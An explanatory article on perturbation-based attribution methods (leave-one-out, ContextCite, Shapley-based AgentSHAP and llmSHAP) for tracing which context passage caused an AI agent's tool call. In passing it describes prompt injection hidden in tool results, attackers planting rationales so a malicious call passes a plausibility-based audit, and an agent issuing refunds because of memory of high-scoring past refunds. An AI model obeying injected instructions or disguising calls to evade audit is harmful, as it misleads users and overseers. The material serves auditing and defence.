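# Do perturbation-based attribution methods show which context caused a language model's tool call?

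## What it means to say that a passage caused a tool call

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or part of a word) comes next. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as searching a mailbox, canceling a flight, or sending money. To take an action, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives at the next step.

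That text, the context, can run to many pages of company policy, user messages, emails, earlier tool results and the model's own notes. When an agent pays the wrong account, the people responsible for it want to know which passage led to the payment. Attribution methods divide the context into units, such as tokens, sentences, messages or whole tool results, and give each unit an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to a given output. Perturbation-based methods compute these scores by removing or altering units and measuring how the output changes. "Contributed" has several reasonable definitions, which can give different scores for the same call.

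### One step of an agent

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes how a tool call works. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a call with a function name, arguments in JSON (a standard format for structured data) and an identifier. The application runs the function and sends back the output with the same identifier. The model then either answers the user or makes another call. In the guide's example, a question about the weather in Paris leads to a call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location.

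The tool definitions are also part of the context. The interface inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions at the top, so a badly worded tool description can influence a call just as an email can. When a model writes out intermediate reasoning, the application has to return that reasoning to the model along with the tool results, so a call late in a task depends partly on text the model wrote itself.

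He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, put the same step into symbols. At step *t* the context is

H_t = (T_u, A_1…A_{t−1}, O_1…O_{t−1}),

where T_u is the user's task, the A's are the agent's past actions and the O's are the observations that came back. From H_t the model samples a new action, which consists of an optional passage of natural language and a set of tool calls. Each call is a pair of a function and its arguments. If the set is empty, the run stops.

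A tool call need not be a mistake for this description to apply. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a customer-service agent that receives a question about a delayed shipment and issues a refund. The step produces no error message, and the customer may well be pleased. The agent's stored memory contained records of earlier refunds that had earned high scores, and the paper's analysis traces the refund to those records. The paper sorts the passages of an agent's history into five types (user input, thought, tool call, observation, memory), any of which can be the source.

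### Why any tool, why this tool, why this argument

For a step with a single call, the probability of the call is a product:

p(call) = p(any tool) × p(this function, given some tool) × p(these arguments, given this function),

with every factor conditional on the context. Different passages can drive different factors. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the case of an airline agent that calls `cancel_reservation`. The choice of that function rests on the airline's policy and on the customer's confirmation. The reservation number in the argument comes from the customer's original request. An auditor checking whether the agent followed policy and an auditor checking where the number came from need different answers about one and the same call.

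A score for the call as a whole combines these answers unevenly. Suppose that deleting the policy lowers the chance of choosing `cancel_reservation` from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of about 2.2 in natural log probability. Now suppose the reservation number is six random letters and digits and appears in only one message. Without that message, the model has to guess among about two billion possibilities, so the log probability of the correct number drops by about 21. The message will score about ten times as high as the policy, although a compliance officer may care only about the policy.

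Developers can control the factors separately to some extent. OpenAI offers one setting that forces the model to call at least one tool and another that forces it to call a particular tool, which leaves only the arguments open. These settings are an imperfect way to find out which passages affect the arguments alone. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's corresponding documentation for the Claude models, a forced call skips the model's reasoning, so it comes from a different process than the one under investigation. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, do not support forced calls.

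### Five choices behind a score

The analyst therefore has to choose which output to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists this among five choices that together determine what a score means. The right-hand column applies the list to tool calls.

| Choice | Options for a tool call |
|---|---|
| Quantity scored | Probability of the call, its logarithm, or the raw score of a single token |
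| What the analyst holds fixed | Earlier actions; the reasoning that came just before the call |
| Output explained | The whole call, the function name, or one argument |
| Generation process | Token by token, with or without written reasoning first |
| Units eligible for credit | Emails and tool results only, or also policies, tool definitions and the model's own reasoning |

For agents, how to treat the model's reasoning is probably the easiest choice to get wrong. Suppose the context includes an invoice, and the model copies the invoice's account number into its reasoning before making the payment. If an analyst deletes the invoice but keeps the reasoning, almost nothing changes, because the number is still there. If the analyst instead has the model reason again without the invoice, the payment may disappear. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader given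 only "invoice: 0.02" can't tell which was measured.

An experimenter must also decide how to remove a unit. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a general framework for methods of this kind, defines each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the effects. With text, the experimenter might delete the passage or replace it with a mask token, neutral padding or a rewritten version. Deleting an email from the middle of a conversation can leave a reply to a message that is no longer there, and the model may respond to that oddity as well as to the missing information.

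### Leave-one-out, and two ways to rerun the model

The simplest score is leave-one-out, also known as occlusion. For a unit *u*,

score(u) = log p(call | context) − log p(call | context without u).

*AttriBoT* (2024), a set of techniques for speeding up this computation, states the formula for answers to questions, and Qian and colleagues use the same difference for sentences in an agent's history. The analyst runs the model on the full context and adds up the log probabilities of the call's tokens. The analyst then deletes *u*, recomputes the sum for the same call, and subtracts the second sum from the first. The difference is positive if *u* made the call more likely and negative if *u* made it less likely. Scoring all *n* units takes *n* + 1 runs.

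*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the logarithm and subtracts the probabilities themselves when scoring passages for models that choose among fixed answers. The two scales can rank units from different calls differently. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 both score 0.69 in natural logarithms, because each halves the probability, but the plain differences are 0.45 and 0.001.

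In both versions, the analyst keeps the original call and measures its probability under an altered context. This is fixed-call scoring. The alternative is replay, in which the agent acts again on the altered context and the analyst checks whether the same call appears. The two methods can give different results. If a deletion lowers the probability of a call from 0.95 to 0.6, fixed-call scoring shows a sizeable effect, but a replay that always takes the most probable next token reproduces the call exactly and shows no effect. Replay can also produce a call that differs only slightly from the original. For example, the agent may pay the same amount to the same account but word the payment note differently, and the analyst then has to decide whether that counts as the same call.

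The choice between fixed-call scoring and replay often depends on access, because fixed-call scoring requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. He and colleagues define the quantity they would like to measure as a difference of log-probabilities, but use replay because they cannot compute that difference through a closed interface. They keep the agent's past actions fixed and rerun only the current step. If the agent replayed the whole task freely, small, harmless differences in planning would accumulate, and a missing call at step nine might have nothing to do with the passage in question.

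### The main families of methods

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes occlusion as masking or replacing each token or span in turn and measuring the change in a target score. The version that matters most for agents is leave-one-out by deletion, which removes each token or span instead. LIME makes many randomly altered copies of the context, fits a simple surrogate model, usually linear, to the language model's responses, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values from game theory, which average a unit's marginal contribution over all orders in which the units could be added. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output score with respect to a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model.

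Simple gradient methods measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in the vectors, without removing anything. They need access to the model's internals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, accordingly treats gradient methods and perturbation methods as separate families. Gradient methods are not strictly perturbation methods, but they are a useful comparison because they take little compute and rest on different assumptions.

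### Faithful or merely convincing

Any of these methods will produce a ranking, but a person's opinion about whether the ranking makes sense is poor evidence of whether it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they rule out tests against human-made answer keys. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

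Agents may also face an attacker. He et al. point out that an attacker can plant a rationale along with a malicious instruction, so that the call looks like a natural part of the user's task. An auditor who relies on plausibility would then clear the call.

Cheng and colleagues show that the two properties can diverge. They trained a small probe on a model's attention weights to predict leave-one-out scores, then compared its rankings with evidence that human annotators had marked for 3,279 questions. The probe matched the annotators better than leave-one-out did on 20 of 24 models, even though leave-one-out scores were its only training targets. It also found the passages supporting the right answer in cases where the model had given a wrong one. This is useful in a tool for finding references, which is what Cheng and colleagues set out to build, but it would be a defect in an account of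 the model's behaviour, because a faithful score should identify whatever caused the wrong answer.

Researchers have not settled on a way to measure faithfulness. They can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem because different proxies can lead to different conclusions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more checkable standard, by which the scores must predict the observed effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind that appeared in the model's training data. Ordinary deletion may well fail the second condition. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful a method is, for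 which models and on which inputs.

### A payment with two sources

A small artificial case lets us compare methods by hand. In a request, U, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier. Two documents in the context, A and B, contain the same account number. The agent makes the payment call with probability 0.9 if the context contains U and at least one of the documents, and with probability 0 otherwise.

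| Units in the context | Probability of the call | Drop from the full context |
|---|---|---|
| U, A, B | 0.9 | |
| A, B | 0 | 0.9 |
| U, B | 0.9 | 0 |
| U, A | 0.9 | 0 |
| U | 0 | 0.9 |

Plain probabilities are more convenient here because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Leave-one-out gives U a score of 0.9 and both A and B a score of 0.

Yet the payment cannot happen without an account number, and only the documents contain one. Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero because it removes only one unit at a time. If A or B is removed, the other still supplies the number. The calculation never uses the last row of the table, where both are missing. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes are each enough for an effect, so it would still have occurred if one of them had been absent.

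A reader could not detect this problem from the scores, which add up to 0.9, the full probability of the call, as if the user's request accounted for all of it. Judged as predictions of interventions, the scores are exactly right for every single removal but badly wrong for the removal of A and B together. The scores for A and B sum to zero, which predicts no change, but removing both eliminates the call. The zero for A is the correct answer to the practical question of whether deleting A alone would have stopped the payment, but it does not show that the payment was independent of the documents.

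Much the same happens in real contexts. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about long documents in which the relevant fact appeared more than once. When they masked the region that annotators had marked as the source, 76 to 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every annotated instance of the fact, only 20 to 53% did. So for 41 to 56% of the correct answers, the region seemed unnecessary when masked alone, even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. Masking random lines of the same area had a much smaller effect. The samples were small, 25 to 32 answers per model, and each input contained a copy by design. But copies are common in practice, appearing for 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports. They are probably even more common in agents' contexts, where an account number in an email,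 for example, tends to reappear in the quoted reply, in a search result and in the model's own reasoning.

The high score for U also has a parallel in research. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the model's output whatever evidence the prompt contains, so perturbation methods may give the question almost all the credit and the informative passages little. Such rankings can also be quite stable across versions of a prompt, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are.

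A model's memory can act as another copy of the information in a passage. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether leave-one-out, which measures the drop when a passage is removed, can distinguish claims a model took from the passage from claims it already knew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. If other passages or the model's training supply the same value, the drop is small whichever source the model relied on. A model is unlikely to have memorized an account number, but it might know the name of a well-known company's bank.

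Removing A and B together shows that the payment depends on the number they share, but not which document the model used. According to Yuan and colleagues, masking one region tests whether that region is necessary, masking every region that contains the fact tests whether the answer depends on it, and no combination of masks identifies which copy the model used. The joint test also requires an analyst to know beforehand which units overlap, because a context of 40 units has 780 pairs and about a trillion subsets, too many to test them all.

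## ContextCite: a linear model fitted to random removals

Leave-one-out misses the two documents in the payment example, and a long context has too many combinations of units to test them all. A compromise is to test a random sample of combinations and fit a simple formula to the results. LIME does this for classifiers, and ContextCite adapts this approach to the context of a language model.

### LIME

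Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to explain single predictions of any classifier without looking inside it. For a text, LIME fits its linear surrogate model to the classifier's outputs on many copies with random words missing. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's prediction, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original. A cap on the number of words with non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation readable.

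One example in the LIME paper was a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheist class, so the high accuracy came partly from a coincidence in the data.

Ribeiro and colleagues aim only for local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate should match the classifier near the original text but may be wrong elsewhere. They warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near that text, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

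### The algorithm

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply the same idea to generated text:

1. Split the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random vector *v* of *d* zeros and ones, each equally likely, and delete the sources marked zero. Repeat this *n* times.
3. Run the model on each shortened context and record *p*, the probability of the original response.
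4. Convert each *p* to log-odds with the logit function, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
5. Fit an intercept *b* and weights *w* by LASSO, which minimises Σ (logit(*p*ᵢ) − *b* − *w*·*v*ᵢ)² + λ Σ |*w*ⱼ|.
6. Use *w*ⱼ as the attribution score of source *j*.

This is fixed-call scoring, with the tool call as the response. ContextCite uses the logit because a linear formula can produce values below 0 or above 1, which are not valid probabilities. The penalty λ Σ |*w*ⱼ| pushes most weights to exactly zero.

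An analyst can reuse the same runs to score one part of the response given the part before it, for instance the account number given the function name. As with an agent's reasoning, these scores can miss context that influenced the later part through the earlier one. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a response gives a man's birth year and then his age. The age may not be attributed to any source, because the model can work it out from the year it has just written.

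### Why 32 removals can serve for 98 sentences

In the paper's main example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about January weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences, and ContextCite scores the sentences using 32 removals. Ordinary least squares would have 99 unknowns and 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. LASSO chooses among them by assuming that few sentences matter. Each sentence is removed independently of the others, so an irrelevant one is unlikely to be missing in exactly those runs where the response became improbable. If only *k* of the *d* sentences matter, the number of removals required grows in proportion to *k* log *d*. Going from 98 sentences to 980, with *k* unchanged, would therefore raise it by only about half.

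In the example, two sentences about temperatures received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The effect of removing both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

To check the assumption more widely, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sources one at a time and counted how many changed the probability of a generated sentence by at least a factor of two. In 95% of cases, there were at most 11 such sources for news summaries and 6 for answers to questions. Single deletions miss sources whose information is repeated elsewhere, so the true number may be higher in repetitive contexts.

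### Scores for the payment example

The payment example has only eight subsets of U, A and B, so we can fit the linear model to all of them without a penalty. The scores are again plain probabilities. The least-squares weight of a unit then equals the average probability of the call with the unit minus the average without it.

| Unit | Average with it | Average without it | Surrogate weight | Leave-one-out |
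|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (request) | 0.675 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| A (document) | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |
| B (document) | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 |

Document A changes the outcome in one of the four possible combinations of the other units, when U is present and B is absent. There it raises the probability from 0 to 0.9, so its average effect across the four combinations is 0.225. Leave-one-out measures a unit's effect only when everything else is present, whereas the surrogate weight measures how much the unit raises the probability on average when the rest of the context is a random subset. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value.

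The weights show that the documents matter, but they predict the effects of particular deletions poorly. The predicted drop is 0.225 for deleting A alone, which would change nothing, and 0.45 for deleting both documents, which would cause a drop of 0.9. ContextCite itself never deletes the user's query, and with U fixed, A and B would each get a weight of 0.45.

If *m* documents contain the account number, each one's weight is 0.9 / 2^m, so each additional copy halves that weight. With five copies, each gets 0.028 and all five together get 0.14, while the request gets 0.87. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* tests for this fragmentation by inserting near-duplicate passages into prompts.

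Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest testing it on removals that weren't used to fit it. In the payment example, that test would be falsely reassuring. The surrogate explains 73% of the variance with two copies and 94% with five, because a random half of the context almost always contains at least one of the five. But it predicts that deleting all five copies would cause a drop of 0.14, when the actual drop is 0.9.

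### The original tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), TyDi QA (questions about a whole Wikipedia article) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and similarity of meaning.

The ContextCite paper measures how far the log probability of a generated sentence falls after the one, three or five top-scoring sources are deleted. For Llama-3-8B, the largest average drops in its charts are a little under 1 on HotpotQA and a little under 2 on news summaries. The paper also reports the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the actual probabilities under random removals. ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat the alternatives on both measures. Leave-one-out by definition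 finds the single most damaging deletion, so any advantage over it on the first measure must come from deleting three or five sources. ContextCite also needs fewer runs on long inputs. TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, so leave-one-out takes about five times as many runs as ContextCite with 32 removals.

The surrogate's predictions of the log-odds themselves were less accurate. On removals held back from the fit, average errors were roughly 2 to 5 for Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, and 6 to 16 for news summaries, depending on the number of removals and whether the fit used LASSO. An error of 2 can separate a probability of 50% from one of 88%. The weights are therefore more reliable for ranking removals than for predicting whether the model would still have produced the response.

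The paper also tests ContextCite on planted causes. An injected instruction changed Llama-3-8B's response in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. One apparent failure with Phi-3-mini may have been a correct attribution. The model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted string. The model refused that topic even without the string.

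A sum of weights can easily represent the effect of a single sentence that overrides everything else. None of these tests involved tool calls, which later sections cover.

### Decisions that need two passages

A sum of weights can describe a call that needs two passages, provided that each passage shifts the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present. For passages P and C, with L standing for the log-odds of the call, the condition is

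L(P and C) − L(P alone) − L(C alone) + L(neither) = 0.

Suppose an airline agent should cancel a reservation only if the context contains both the customer's confirmation and a policy that allows the cancellation. The table gives log-odds for two imaginary agents, with probabilities in brackets.

| In the context | Agent for which each passage helps alone | Agent for which neither helps alone |
|---|---|---|
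| Policy and confirmation | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| Policy only | −3 (5%) | −8 (0.03%) |
| Confirmation only | −3 (5%) | −8 (0.03%) |
| Neither | −8 (0.03%) | −8 (0.03%) |

In practice, both agents cancel only when they have both passages. The left column satisfies the condition, and weights of 5 and 5 reproduce it exactly. The right column violates it, but least squares gives the same weights. The surrogate is then off by 2.5 in every row and predicts a 38% probability of cancelling with the full context. The two agents get identical scores, and only checking the fit would distinguish them. Still, both passages rank high for both agents, which may be all an auditor wants to know.

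Other combinations cause larger errors in a linear model's scores. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The praise comes from "never" and "fails" together, but methods that score single words give each of them a positive score. *SPEX* uses a surrogate that adds terms for combinations of units. On large inputs from film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph), this surrogate reproduced model outputs up to 20% better than single-unit scores did. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way term consisted of the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary.

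A linear model could fit poorly because there were too few removals. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by increasing the number of removals. The LASSO fit levelled off while a surrogate that included combinations of units kept improving, which suggests that the linear form was the limit. The surrogate's fit was about 15 to 25% better on average, but it needs many runs, about 1,300 to 5,300 for an input of 100 units by the paper's formula. Several of the datasets also used single words as units, and words depend on their neighbours more than sentences do. ContextCite's rank correlations were also lower for words. The case against linear scores is therefore weaker when the units are whole emails or tool results, except where they repeat one another.

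### Half-empty contexts

With 98 sources, a random removal keeps 49 on average and almost never more than 68. ContextCite weights every removal equally, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. ContextCite's linear model therefore mainly describes how the language model behaves with about half the sources removed, while an auditor usually wants to know how it behaves with the full context.

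An agent missing half of its instructions and messages may ask a question or choose another tool, which would make the original call improbable in nearly every run. The logit scale then magnifies differences among tiny probabilities. A fall from 1% to 0.01% is a drop of 4.6 on this scale, while a fall from 90% to 50% is a drop of 2.2. The weights may therefore mostly reflect which parts of the context make an already improbable call slightly less improbable.

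Calls with many requirements are especially hard to attribute. Suppose a payment needs five units: the request, the tool definition, a policy, a confirmation and the account number. A random half of the context contains all five in only one of 32 draws on average, and there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs includes them all. Keeping the request and the tool definition in every run would help, but then neither would get a score.

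Sampling closer to the full context removes few units per run, so each run provides little information about the others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their equal weighting with Kernel SHAP, a variant of LIME that puts most weight on nearly full and nearly empty contexts. Equal weighting found more influential sources, particularly with few runs, though this comparison also used questions and summaries.

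In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) start from the full context instead. They compute how the output changes as tokens fade out, and use the derivatives to estimate all leave-one-out values at once. If the model responds smoothly enough to fading, they can prove a bound on the error using a number of evaluations that does not grow with the length of the context. They note that surrogate methods have no such guarantee for modern models. However, their method needs access to the model's internals, and its estimates have the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out.

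### Longer inputs

The LIME approach needs even more runs to score single words in a long document, because the number of runs has to grow with the number of units. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a linear model over attention weights and reuses it across examples, so it doesn't need new removals for each response. Two methods from 2026 keep LIME's removals but use a smaller proxy model for part of the computation.

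*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy to choose which part of the document to examine. It applies LIME to paragraphs, keeps the highest-scoring ones, splits them into smaller pieces and repeats. The analyst then removes random words from the chosen region only and runs the target model. This also keeps the altered texts much closer to the full context.

They tested yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, and measured the average fall in the probability of the answer after deleting the top-scoring words. The results with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the proxy were:

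| Target model and documents | Plain LIME, top 100 words | Focus-LIME, top 10 words | Focus-LIME, top 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contracts | 0 | 0.221 | 0.753 |
| DeepSeek V3, contracts | 0 | 0.164 | 0.775 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0 | 0.102 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V3, papers | 0 | 0.074 | 0.375 |

Plain LIME had 1,000 samples per test, far too few for documents with thousands of words. Scores computed entirely on the proxy, with 10,000 samples, were also 0. The improvement is large, but the baseline is weak, and the paper does not include ContextCite in a sentence-level comparison.

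Holding the rest of the document fixed also brings back the problem with copies. If the region includes the request and document A but not document B, then B is present in every run and A scores zero, as it does under leave-one-out.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) makes fixed-call scoring possible for closed models by doing the whole calculation on the proxy. The closed model writes its response once. A small open model, Qwen-8B, then computes the probability of that response under each altered input, and a linear surrogate gives more weight to inputs close to the original. On 50 general-knowledge questions with hand-labelled influential words, RoPE-LIME scored 0.51 on F1, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for an earlier method that queries the closed model for every altered prompt.

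On HotpotQA inputs of 9 to 11 sentences, RoPE-LIME scored 0.46 and leave-one-out scored 0.27. On inputs of 12 or more sentences, the scores were 0.69 and 0.30. Only 24 examples were that long, and Picov and Goru chose the best sampling settings on the same examples they report. The second-best settings scored 0.48. These inputs are far shorter than an agent's history.

Both tests compare the scores with human labels, so they measure plausibility. Qwen-8B's scores could match those labels even if the closed model relied on something else. RoPE-LIME also takes the absolute value of each weight, so a policy that made a payment less likely can get the same score as an email that made it more likely.

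## AgentSHAP and llmSHAP: Shapley values for a model whose output varies

In the payment example, the surrogate weights of the request and the two documents add up to 1.125, although the probability of the call is only 0.9. Leave-one-out gives the whole 0.9 to the request. The Shapley value divides exactly 0.9 among the three units and gives interchangeable units equal shares. These guarantees assume that the same context always produces the same result, which is not true of most agents.

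### The definition

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In attribution, the players are context units, and v(S) is the result when the context contains only the units in S. Here, v(S) is the probability of the original call. With *n* units in total, the set N, the Shapley value of unit *u* is

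φ(u) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {u}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain *u*. The second bracket is the difference *u* makes when it joins S. For the first, imagine building up the context one unit at a time in a random order. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before *u*.

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, list four properties of the value:

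- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N), the result with everything present. If an empty context already gives some result, they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two units that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a unit that never makes any difference scores zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two results are the sums of their separate scores.

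Linearity is useful when an agent might word a payment note in two ways. The probability that it makes the payment with either wording is the sum of the two probabilities, so the analyst can also add the two wordings' scores. This doesn't work with log probabilities.

### Six orders of three units

Three units have six possible orders. In each order of the payment example, the unit that completes the requirements gets the whole 0.9.

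| Order of arrival | U (request) | A (document) | B (document) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| U, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A, U, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, U | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, U, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, U | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.15** | **0.15** |

The documents now get some credit, and the scores sum to the right total, which is all that efficiency guarantees. But like the surrogate weights, the scores can't be used to predict the effects of deletions. The two documents' scores add up to 0.3, while deleting both has an effect of 0.9.

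When five documents each contain the account number, each document gets a Shapley value of 0.03 and the request gets 0.75. If the analyst keeps the request in every run and scores only the documents, each document gets 0.18, which adds up to the full 0.9. ContextCite would give each document a weight of 0.056 in the same setup, or 0.28 in total. Shapley values therefore handle repeated information better, provided that the request isn't one of the scored units.

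Shapley values also draw on a wider range of context sizes than ContextCite does. In a random ordering of the n units, the number that come before *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. With 98 sentences, contexts of 90 sentences therefore count as much as contexts of 49, whereas ContextCite almost never tests a context of 90. But contexts of three or four sentences count just as much, and an agent given so little context may be doing something entirely different from what it does with the full context.

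### Sampling instead of 2^n runs

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2^n subsets, too many for a long context. The usual shortcut averages over a random sample of orders. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, the analyst runs the model on the empty context, then adds the units one at a time in the sampled order, running the model again after each addition. One order takes n + 1 runs and gives a marginal contribution for every unit. A hundred orders of 40 units would take 4,100 runs, which is feasible for short contexts but takes a lot of computation for long ones.

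The estimate is right on average, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the payment example, a sample of 25 orders gives document A a standard error of 0.067 around its true score of 0.15. The true gap between A and B is zero, but the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.10, so a report that ranked A well above B could easily be the result of chance.

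Mitchell and colleagues describe two standard ways to reduce this error. Antithetic sampling pairs each order with its reverse, so a unit that arrives early in one arrives late in the other. With the same number of orders, this halves the variance of U's estimate in the payment example and cuts the variance of A's estimate by a fifth. Stratified sampling makes sure each unit appears at a range of positions.

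Kernel SHAP, the variant of LIME, estimates the same values from a sample of subsets. Its estimates satisfy the properties on average, but any single estimate may not. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, checked Kernel SHAP scores computed from 1,500 subsets for efficiency, symmetry and the dummy property. It found deviations from all three, partly because the checks themselves were noisy.

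### AgentSHAP: tools as the units

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computes a Shapley value for each tool available to an agent. The value of a set of tools is the cosine similarity between the agent's response with only those tools and its response with all of them. An embedding model turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.

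The method runs the model with each tool removed in turn, then with randomly chosen subsets of the tools, until it has covered about half of all possible subsets. With eight tools, that means about 130 runs instead of 256. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of tools. With 20 tools, the same rule would require about 524,000 runs, while sampling 100 random orders of the tools would require 2,100.

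Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on questions about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. In the consistency test, three runs on each of nine prompts produced score vectors with a mean cosine similarity of 0.945, and the expected tool ranked first every time. Horovicz concludes that the sampling gives stable estimates.

This was an easy test. The agent had only three tools, which have eight subsets, and by the paper's formula each run covers up to six of them, so the choice of subsets could not vary much between runs. Cosine similarity is also not very sensitive to differences between runs. It ignores the overall size of the scores, so it would hardly reflect a change like the one in the calculator's score for one sum, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. If one run gave three tools scores of 1, 0 and 0 and another gave 1, 0.35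 and 0, the similarity would still be 0.94.

In a second test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring tool lowered it by 0.05. This difference is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because the method had already used those same single removals to compute the scores, so some agreement was guaranteed.

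The third test is more informative. Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel booking service. These scored 0.07 on average, while the expected tool scored 0.53. The expected tool scored highest for six of seven prompts. But "expected" still means the tool a person would choose for the question, so if the model worked out a sum without the calculator, a low score for the calculator would be correct.

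AgentSHAP shows which of the available tools shaped the response, not which text caused a call. If a malicious email tricked an agent into sending money, the payment tool would get a high score because the agent could not have paid without it. The tool would get much the same score if the user had asked for the payment. Removing a tool also both deletes its description from the context and takes away an ability. The value function is poorly suited to auditing payments too, because two confirmations that differ in one digit of the account number probably have almost identical embeddings.

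An analyst who wants to know about the text could use Horovicz and Goldshmidt's *TokenSHAP*, a related method that works on tokens or longer pieces of a prompt. The other difficulty would remain, because the agent may still respond differently each time it runs.

### llmSHAP: which guarantees survive

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows what happens to the Shapley properties when v(S) comes from a randomly sampled response, and compares four variants. The last column applies the paper's formulas to ten units and adds the count for leave-one-out.

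| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Runs for 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley value, one saved result per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three units | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

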